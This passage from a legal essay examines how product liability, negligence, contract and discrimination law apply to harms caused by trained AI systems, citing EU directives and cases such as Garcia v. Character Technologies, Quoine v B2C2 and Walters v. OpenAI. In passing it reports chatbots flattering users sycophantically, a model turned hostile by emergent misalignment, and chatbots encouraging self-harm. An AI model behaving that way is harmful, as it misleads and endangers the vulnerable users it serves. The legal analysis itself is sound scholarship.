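|---|---|
| Software is a product (Article 4) | Yes |
| Expected safety decides whether a product is defective (Article 7) | Yes |
| Learning after sale counts in that assessment (Article 7) | Yes, and it presupposes learning |
| The defendant must disclose evidence (Article 9) | Yes, for evidence the defendant has |
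| Breaking a mandatory safety rule leads to a presumption of defect (Article 10) | Depends on the rule |
| An obvious malfunction leads to the same presumption (Article 10) | Yes, if people agree what normal behavior is |
| Excessive difficulty of proof can lead to a presumption (Article 10) | Yes |
| The manufacturer answers for software within its control (Article 11) | Yes |
| A defect that nobody could have discovered is a defense (Article 11) | Yes, but learned behavior makes it harder to apply |

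The directive lists software as a product without requiring a person to have written it, and its preamble includes AI systems and cloud software. This avoids the argument about human authorship that Emotional Perception made in the UK patent case. The preamble also excludes information from what counts as a product, so a manufacturer isn't liable merely because an e-book contains bad advice. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as information in this sense.

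Among other circumstances, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. The European Commission's first draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), mentioned only learning after deployment. According to the final preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, so the legislators plainly anticipated behavior that nobody programmed. The clause on continued learning doesn't directly help the woman if the car's weights haven't changed since it left the factory, but the general test covers a model that learned something dangerous before the sale.

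The test doesn't settle how safe a self-driving car should be. Suppose the car injures fewer people per kilometer than human drivers do. The carmaker could say that nobody is entitled to expect more. The woman could reply that any attentive driver would have seen her in the headlights, and that an average is weak evidence of the safety she could expect on that road. Her reply seems stronger under a test based on expectations than under an American comparison of total risks and benefits. Article 7 does protect the carmaker from a finding of defect based solely on the existence of a better product or an update.

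The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The applicant on 3.2 whom the bank's lending program refused has suffered none of these, so the directive would not help even if a court thought the program badly flawed. This would also be true if a programmer had set the threshold instead of the program learning it.

### Evidence, presumptions and updates

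A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 requires the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. A court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It may also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

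The most useful evidence for the woman would be the sensor recording, the results of tests on night scenes, and a count of the training images that showed people pushing bicycles. She would learn almost nothing from a printout of the weights. Disclosure covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a carmaker that never tested the model on people pushing bicycles would have no results to disclose. It also couldn't disclose an explanation of the failure if it didn't have one. A useful order would therefore let her expert run the model, but the directive doesn't explicitly say that courts can require this.

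The court must presume a defect if the carmaker refuses to disclose its evidence. It must also do so if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or that the car did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to protect people like her. Compliance with a technical standard is also evidence of safety, but it doesn't by itself defeat her claim. A car that drives into a visible person on an empty road has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way. This is harder to say of a chatbot that agrees with a user slightly too readily over several months.

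Article 10(4) is the provision best suited to trained models. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever she can't prove. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of difficult proof. The woman might show that cars of the same type had failed to recognize several other people pushing bicycles. The carmaker could rebut the presumption, for example with a replay in which the model recognizes her but she steps out too late for any car to stop.

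The directive also covers models that change after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defense if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause is within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. If the carmaker retrains the model after the sale and the new version stops recognizing people with bicycles, it can't argue that the car was safe when sold. If it learns about the failure and sends no fix, it may be liable for that as well. Someone else who substantially modifies the product can count as its manufacturer.

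The woman doesn't have to find out whose training caused the failure, either. If another company supplied the vision model, the carmaker is still liable for the finished car, and the supplier may also be liable if its component made the car defective. If both are liable, she can claim the whole amount from either and leave them to argue between themselves. This arrangement suits behavior that results from one company's weights combined with another's software.

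### When nobody could have found the defect

Article 11 excuses a manufacturer that proves the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so developers do not meet it just by saying, as they often truthfully do, that they did not foresee what a model would do. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice looked to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew or its industry usually did.

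The carmaker in the bicycle case would almost certainly fail to show that the defect was undiscoverable. Anyone could have discovered it by having people push bicycles in front of the car at night, even without understanding why the model misses those people. After the Tempe crash, the need for such a test was obvious.

The arguments are more evenly balanced for language models. Before Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in February 2025, a developer could have argued that nobody knew training on insecure code could make a model hostile in general conversation. A claimant could answer that a few ordinary questions would have revealed the hostility, whatever its cause. If the behavior appeared only after one strange sentence, a test could have found it in principle, but no tester would have known which of the vast number of possible prompts to try.

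German case law suggests how a court might treat that situation. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a hairline crack. It held that the bottler couldn't use the defense merely because nobody could have found the crack in that bottle, since the danger of such cracks was well known. Everybody in the industry knows that trained models have blind spots, so by analogy a developer couldn't use the defense merely because a particular one was hard to find. A developer would reply that "models have blind spots" describes the danger so generally that the defense would never succeed. The objection is fair, and courts will probably have to decide how specific the known danger must be.

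Control over updates weakens the defense further. The manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of sale or, if it kept control of the product afterward, while it had that control. A company that sold a model in 2027 and can still update it in 2028 can't rely only on what researchers knew in 2027.

### Chatbots as products in American courts

In the United States, claimants often must first establish that software is a product. The leading early ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the Character.AI app at 14. He became attached to chatbots that played fictional characters and killed himself in February 2024. Garcia sued the company that made the app, its founders and Google.

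The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judge assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. But an earlier Florida ruling had treated the Lyft app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. The *Garcia* court followed that distinction and held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

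Some of the alleged defects are ordinary software features that people decided to include or omit. Garcia complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and didn't let them exclude indecent content. She also alleged, in the court's summary, that the characters "are programmed to employ human mannerisms", such as stuttering or typing "Uhm". A language model trained on human dialogue could easily have learned to do this without anyone programming it, though developers may also have encouraged it. In its order, the court didn't examine which happened.

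If later courts treat everything a model has learned to say as expression, product liability will cover the age check and the reporting button but not the conversations that caused the harm. Courts could more sensibly treat a single sentence as expression and a tendency that appears across thousands of conversations as part of the design. A company can measure such a tendency, retrain the model and compare versions, as OpenAI did with flattery and goblins. The *Garcia* court left this approach open by reasoning that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

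The lack of an author helped Garcia with another issue, the companies' argument that the First Amendment, which protects speech, barred the whole case. The judge wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and said the companies had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model should count. The order relies on a 2024 opinion in which US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished between an algorithm that carries out a person's choice to exclude a message and an AI tool that itself determines what is hateful. A company that says nobody chose the chatbot's words may therefore find it harder to claim that those words express anybody's message.

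The court also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, based on allegations that it had contributed the underlying technology and helped to integrate it. The failure-to-warn claim survived too, since Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. The order quotes the federal definition of AI, which refers to "human-defined objectives", in a footnote, but the court does not use the definition in its reasoning about products.

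The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as extending to AI the reasoning courts had applied to social media design. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants "false hope". The ruling is good authority for letting such a case begin, but it offers little guidance on how a claimant would prove a defect in the model itself.

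Many more cases are under way. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine v. OpenAI* (Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, rely on the consumer expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

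The National Law Review counts twelve coordinated cases in which claimants object to ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" and to inadequate safety testing. The phrase describes a learned tendency as a design, so these cases could test whether courts accept that description. For that, claimants would have to connect the tendency to choices OpenAI made, such as using a reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that at least the company that holds the data can find such connections.

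Other proceedings in 2026 have not settled the matter. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, in a ruling that concerned parallel cases in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In May, Google argued in another suicide case that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). If a court accepted that argument generally, a company would face less liability risk for a system that generates new responses than for one that repeats a fixed script. That seems backwards, because only the company that releases the generative system can test and change it.

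In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing features that addicted young users. Negligence depends on fault, so the verdict doesn't decide whether software is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California courts should treat the features of social media platforms as products. Chatbot cases are also increasing. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a product liability claim about Gemini on school-issued laptops.

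Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products or services. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would apply design defect, failure to warn and other traditional product liability standards to AI developers, according to the National Law Review. Several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Even if a statute classified AI systems as products, claimants would still have to identify a reasonable alternative design where the law requires one.

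### Side effects that nobody wrote

Product law has long dealt with behavior that nobody designed. Chemists choose a molecule for what they hope it will do, but they don't design its side effects. Companies and regulators discover these in clinical trials, describe them on the label, and watch for more after the medicine goes on sale. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

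American law doesn't treat a medicine as defective just because it harms some patients. The American Law Institute's 1965 *Restatement* calls certain products "unavoidably unsafe", such as the rabies vaccine of the time. The vaccine sometimes did serious damage, but untreated rabies kills. A manufacturer that prepares such a product properly and gives a proper warning is not strictly liable for selling it. Under the 1998 version, a prescription drug has a defective design only if no informed doctor would prescribe it to any group of patients.

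The comparison shows that a court doesn't need to know why a product does harm before it can judge the product. Trials measure results, and so can tests of a driving model. The limits of small samples are the same too. If a side effect has a true rate p, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

p = 3 / n

so a trial of 3,000 patients without a single case is still compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A million users could then suffer up to about 1,000 cases. Likewise, a car that recognizes all of 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians might still miss 1 in 1,000. And if nobody in the sample was pushing a bicycle, the result says very little about people who are.

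Models are easier to test than medicines in one respect, because a tester can run identical copies on the same scene thousands of times, with one detail changed, without risking anybody's health. But a medicine's chemistry stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may retrain a model every month or change its prompt overnight. Earlier test results are then weaker evidence about the product people are using. Users also give language models far more varied inputs than the doses and conditions that doctors plan for, and some users try to make a model misbehave.

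Warnings also work differently. A drug company usually warns a doctor, who knows the patient and can choose another treatment, but a lonely teenager using a chatbot has no such intermediary. Patients also risk side effects in the hope of benefiting from the medicine. The woman with the bicycle gets no benefit from someone else's car and has no chance to refuse the risk.

The comparison with medicines is weakest on unavoidable danger. Changing a molecule to remove a side effect makes a different medicine, which may not work and needs new trials. A developer can often add a filter, retrain on better data or restore an earlier version and still sell the same product. Retraining may cause new failures, as the bicycle figures show, so some dangers may be hard to remove. But the developer should have to show this by testing the alternatives, and the absence of explicit programming is not evidence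 that the behavior was unavoidable.

New drugs also need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires substantial evidence that they work and adequate tests of their safety. A general chatbot needs no comparable approval, so a lawsuit may be the first time anyone outside the company examines how it behaves. A lenient rule for unavoidable side effects is easier to justify when a regulator has already weighed them against the benefits.

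European law shows that a legislature can model rules for other products on its rules for medicines without being lenient to manufacturers. Spain has long denied makers of medicines and food the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect. Under Article 18 of the new directive, member states can keep such rules, and can introduce them for other specific categories of product if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could therefore make manufacturers of self-driving cars liable even for failures that no test could have revealed.

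## Fault, knowledge and foreseeability

Strict product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to private property. Someone who loses money or suffers reputational harm because of an AI system usually has to rely on other law, which often depends on what a person knew, intended or should have foreseen. With a trained model, a court has to decide whose state of mind counts when nobody chose the output. The clearest judicial answer so far comes from a cryptocurrency dispute and assumes that a programmer wrote the behavior.

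### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange where people traded one cryptocurrency for another. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the company also did about 98% of the market-making there, placing standing offers to buy and sell so that other customers would always have someone to trade with. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that placed these offers. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped, and the list of open offers shrank over the next six days.

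B2C2, another trader on the exchange, used software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the list. Boonen realized that the list might be empty, which would stop the software, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

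On April 19 the exchange's software, relying on the distorted prices, flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side didn't know but ought to have known, and behaved unconscionably. The two customers believed they would trade near the market price. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so the court had to decide whose knowledge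 counted.

### The programmer's state of mind

Four of the five judges decided for B2C2 on the contract. Their reasoning about knowledge has five steps.

1. The people on both sides were unaware of the trades when the programs made them, so what they knew at that moment can't settle the question.
2. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output.
3. Such a program "will do just what it was programmed to do".
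4. Any knowledge behind its output must therefore be the programmer's.
5. A court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that an offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and wrote the program to take advantage of that.

Boonen had not done so. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and the judges accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his company. He could have known of the customers' mistake only by foreseeing a long chain of failures on someone else's exchange. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken only about whether the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of their contracts. This holding was nearly enough to defeat the defense by itself, so the reasoning about programmers was partly a backup argument.

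Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the majority's test required the programmer to predict the future. He would have asked instead what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 itself had recognized an error, and Boonen emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since everyone saw the error at once and reversing it harmed nobody else.

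The majority replied that traders who choose automated dealing give up the chance to check each trade before it binds them, and that they could have negotiated a right of review. This is a good argument for certainty in a fast market, but it seems harsh when the price is 250 times too high and both sides can see why.

### Determinism and authorship

The third step fails for a trained model. The majority treated "the same input always gives the same output" and "the program does what somebody programmed it to do" as equivalent. Both were true of Boonen's software, but one doesn't follow from the other.

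Suppose a language model is choosing the next word in a reply to a customer, and its weights give "refund" a probability of 0.6, "voucher" 0.3 and "apology" 0.1. If the developer sets the system to always pick the most likely word, it will output "refund" every time. If the developer sets it to pick at random in those proportions, it will output "refund" about six times in ten. The setting determines whether the system is deterministic, but in both cases nobody programmed the probabilities explicitly.

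| | Same input, same output | Output can vary |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the behavior | B2C2's software; an income threshold typed by a programmer | A program that draws a raffle winner |
| Training produced the behavior | An income threshold calculated from records; a language model that always takes the likeliest word | A chatbot that draws among likely words |

Others have made the same link. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, contrasts machine learning with rule-based systems, which are given their rules by people and are "therefore more determinative". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, asks whose mental state counts when a company makes contracts through AI that is not deterministic. The question is fair after *Quoine*,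 but it arises equally for a deterministic system whose rules nobody wrote.

Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a pricing model on several years of trading, rewarded it for profit and frozen its weights, and that the model also asked for 10 bitcoin when the list was nearly empty. The model would be deterministic as the court defined the word, but there would be no point in asking Boonen why he chose 10, because he would not have chosen it. The model might have learned that very high offers are profitable when an exchange breaks down, and so exploited other people's mistakes without anyone at B2C2 having thought of doing so. If the court looked only for a programmer's knowledge, it would find none, and a company would be safer from this defense with a trained model than with written rules.

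Parts of the majority's test could still apply to trained models. The judges took into account what the programmer, or anyone running the program, learned up to the moment of the contract. If B2C2's tests had shown the model making absurd offers in empty markets, and the company had kept it running to collect the profits, a court could find that the company had the required knowledge. The judges also said that a programmer needn't foresee the precise mistake, only the type. A court could therefore ask what the people who trained, tested and ran a model knew about its tendencies.

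Lord Mance's test needs less adjustment because it doesn't depend on how the software was built. It works best when the error is obvious, such as a price 250 times too high. It would help less if a model sold at slightly too low a price for a year.

None of the judges claimed to settle the law for AI. The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

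### What a careful company has to foresee

Negligence doesn't usually depend on what anyone knew about a particular output. The California Legislature's analysis *AB 316* lists the usual elements as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link and damage. Foreseeability matters to several of them, and the result can depend on how specifically a court describes what the defendant had to foresee.

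Two older cases on foreseeability had different outcomes. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. An eight-year-old boy knocked one into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer responsible because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case, decided two years earlier, a ship's operators had spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. They could have foreseen that it would foul a wharf but not that it would catch fire on the water, so they were not liable for the fire.

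The approach in *Hughes* fits trained models fairly well. A developer might not have foreseen that training on insecure code would make a chatbot hostile, but anyone selling a chatbot knew that chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice, whatever the cause. If a court describes the harm as dangerous advice, the developer can't avoid liability by showing that it came about in a new way. The claimant must still show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm.

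Reasonable care doesn't require predicting individual outputs either. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a failure to take a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions about refunds each year, gets 1 in 200 wrong, and costs each misled customer C$650. It would mislead about 500 customers a year, for an expected loss of C$325,000. A C$40,000 filter that checks answers against the airline's policy and catches 80% of the errors would prevent C$260,000 of those losses a year. An airline that refused to buy the filter would look careless, even though nobody could have predicted which customers the chatbot would mislead.

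In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him that he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after traveling, but it also linked to a page that contradicted this. The airline refused him a refund, and the tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

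Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this argument remarkable and said that it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In the tribunal's view, it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static web page.

Sookman (2024) treats *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a step beyond earlier cases, which dealt with "pre-programmed automated tools". That may overstate the difference, because Air Canada's chatbot may well have followed a script too. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt consulted it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked to decide the case. But it also heard no evidence about how the airline had tested the chatbot, and a better-prepared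 company with a trained model would surely present some.

### Knowing that a model makes mistakes

OpenAI presented that kind of evidence when a radio host, Mark Walters, sued it in Georgia. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, and it invented an allegation that Walters had embezzled money. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that Riehl knew ChatGPT invented things, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and worked out within 90 minutes that the allegation was false. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

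Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would make false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal, the judge replied that a publisher isn't negligent just because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise a developer would be liable for every error however much care it took, which would be strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

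The ruling doesn't mean that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI could hardly have argued that it was, because it had itself warned of false statements. Walters lost on negligence because he didn't show a lack of care. Knowledge of the particular output mattered because the court treated Walters as a public figure, so he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The AEI's account of the case quotes the court's finding that there was no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false.

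That standard suits an editor who reads an article before printing it. Nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answers before users do, so a public figure could rarely meet the standard, except perhaps after complaining about a false statement that ChatGPT then kept repeating. Unlike in negligence, the lack of a human author can defeat such a claim almost by itself.

A brief submitted to the court suggested a middle way, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. It said that awareness of the general risk of invented answers should not be enough, but that a claimant could succeed by identifying a design decision that would have prevented the output. Walters might have proposed a check that stops the system from summarizing documents it can't have seen, since the lawsuit Riehl asked about began after the cutoff date of the ChatGPT version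 he was using. The argument would then be about what OpenAI could have built, which a court can investigate, rather than what it knew about one sentence.

Large developers help to set the negligence standard, which weakens it. The court relied on unrebutted expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors, and Goldman points out that the company effectively sets its own industry standard, which smaller firms may struggle to meet. Warnings may also count for less as people come to trust AI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects this trust to make it harder to argue that users don't take a chatbot's answers as fact. Tedone adds that Walters might still have failed under English law, because a claimant must show serious harm to reputation and the only reader didn't believe the story.

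### Discrimination without intent

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. As *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains, the claimant must identify a neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for its business. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs without that effect.

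Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women. The shortlisting rates are 20% and 14%, and 17% overall. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would typically produce a gap of about

√(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0168

or 1.7 percentage points. The actual gap of 6 points is about 3.6 times as large, and a difference that big would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. A woman who sued would not need to find a biased line of code, or know whether the tool had one. A trained model also makes the last step easier to investigate, since an expert can retrain it and see whether another version is as accurate with a smaller gap.

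*Mobley v. Workday* is testing this approach in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through systems run by Workday, which sells hiring software, and every application failed. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 the court let his disparate impact claim proceed and refused to draw an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. The court held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an "agent" of its customers. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that this was because the customers had plausibly handed Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

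In May 2025 the court allowed Mobley to notify other older applicants so they could join the age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that courts grant this kind of preliminary certification almost routinely. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate impact claim. HR Dive says two federal appeals courts share this view. The judge declined to dismiss the central claims on June 22, 2026, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

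Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop using the disparate impact doctrine in civil rights enforcement. Private claimants like Mobley can still rely on it. Without it, they would have to prove that someone intended to discriminate, and they would have little evidence of intent if a model had learned its selection patterns from old records.

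### Barring the autonomy defense

California has barred by statute the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, took effect in January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section's definition of AI follows the OECD's revised definition.

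The problem was mostly hypothetical. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with this defense, and gave *Moffatt* as its example of an attempt. It relied on a news report that attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, though the words were the tribunal's. One sponsor of the bill argued that California could not wait decades for courts to reject the defense.

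Business groups worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In response, the legislature stated that defendants can still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer therefore can't blame the model instead of itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. The two arguments may use much of the same evidence, and judges will have to tell them apart.

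If Walters sued OpenAI under California law, AB 316 would prevent the company from blaming ChatGPT, but he would still need to show a lack of care because the act doesn't make anyone liable. The act is mainly useful because it settles who can be a defendant, so a court can go straight to examining what that defendant did.

### A presumption that the EU abandoned

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have kept national rules on fault but made causation easier for claimants to prove. A court would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the carelessness, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to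 prove the link between the carelessness and the output.

This presumption would have addressed a difficulty with learned behavior. Suppose a vendor carelessly trains a hiring tool on records that leave out most women, and the tool rejects a well-qualified woman. She may be able to prove the carelessness and the rejection, but not that better records would have changed her result. The presumption would have supplied that causal link, and the vendor could have rebutted it by retraining the tool on proper records and showing that it still rejected her.

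In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new product liability directive contains similar presumptions, but it doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. For those claims, people in the EU still depend on national rules about fault and proof, and on any rights they have under discrimination and data protection law.

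### The debate in England and Wales

The Law Commission's 2025 paper is more exploratory and makes no proposals. It describes how AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, beat professional players with strategies that nobody had expressly taught it, and raises the problem of systems that pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't intend. It mentions one "potentially radical" option, giving AI systems some form of legal personality, but doubts that current systems are advanced enough to justify it.

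The reason to consider giving AI systems legal personality is that there might otherwise be cases where no person or company is liable for what an AI system did. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personality* (2025) quotes the phrase "liability gaps" for these cases. But an AI system that could be sued would need its own money to pay damages. Unless the law forced its developers to provide that money, legal personality could widen these gaps, because companies could point to the system as the proper defendant.

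The Law Commission has since taken on narrower work. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes projects on product liability and emerging technologies, and on automated decisions in the public sector.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, gave a more confident answer in a legal statement. It published the statement on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that English law can already resolve most disputes over AI harm without special legislation. The statement doesn't bind courts.

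The Taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that, in the draft, this meant technology with unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and limited user control. None of these features requires training, so the definition could cover a complex enough set of hand-written rules. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce expects more autonomy to make a developer's liability more likely. That seems sensible, since users with less control over a system are less able to prevent harm.

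Yet the Taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. If unpredictable output is part of what makes something AI, a developer could describe almost any harm as unforeseeable. The two positions are compatible only if courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, as in *Hughes*, without requiring anyone to have foreseen the output itself.

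### Animals and employees

The law has long dealt with harm caused by animals, which nobody programs. English law makes the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, liable without fault for the damage it does. A dog's keeper is liable without fault only under certain conditions, one of which is that the keeper knew about the characteristic that made the dog dangerous. Many American states similarly hold owners liable without fault once they know that a pet has a dangerous tendency. In 2010 the roboticist Richard Kelley and colleagues proposed treating robots much like domesticated animals.

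The comparison fits learned behavior in one respect. What matters is whether the owner knew the dog's tendencies, not whether the owner foresaw a particular bite. A developer who has seen a model encourage self-harm in tests likewise knows the model has that tendency, even if the developer can't predict what it will say in the next conversation.

But a rule based on actual knowledge rewards owners who don't look for problems, and a developer can look much more thoroughly than a dog owner can. The rule also works poorly at the scale of AI. If an update harms 1 user in 100,000 and ten million people use it on the first day, it will harm about 100 people before the company has properly investigated the first complaint. The stricter rule for tigers avoids both problems, but legislators would have to decide which models it should cover, and the same model may be harmless in a spelling tool and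 dangerous in a crisis helpline. Developers also choose a model's training data and rewards, which gives them more influence over its behavior than most owners have over a dog's.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. The legal scholar Anat Lior argued in 2020 for a similar rule for AI. If a court found that the system's conduct would have been careless in a person doing the same job, the company using the system would pay, and nobody would have to establish what a programmer knew.

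Existing English law doesn't allow this directly. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that somebody else committed, and Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce concluded an AI can't itself be liable because it has no legal personality. A legislature could change the rule, but it would have to decide which company counts as the employer. In the hiring example with four companies, that could be the retailer, which gives the tool its daily instructions, or one of the companies that shaped the model's behavior by training it.

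It would also have to deal with the fact that employers usually aren't liable for employees who act entirely outside their jobs. A company whose AI agent did something nobody asked for could claim that the agent was acting on its own, which is close to the defense that California has just abolished. And some tasks, such as talking to a million people at once, have no human standard to apply because no employee does them.

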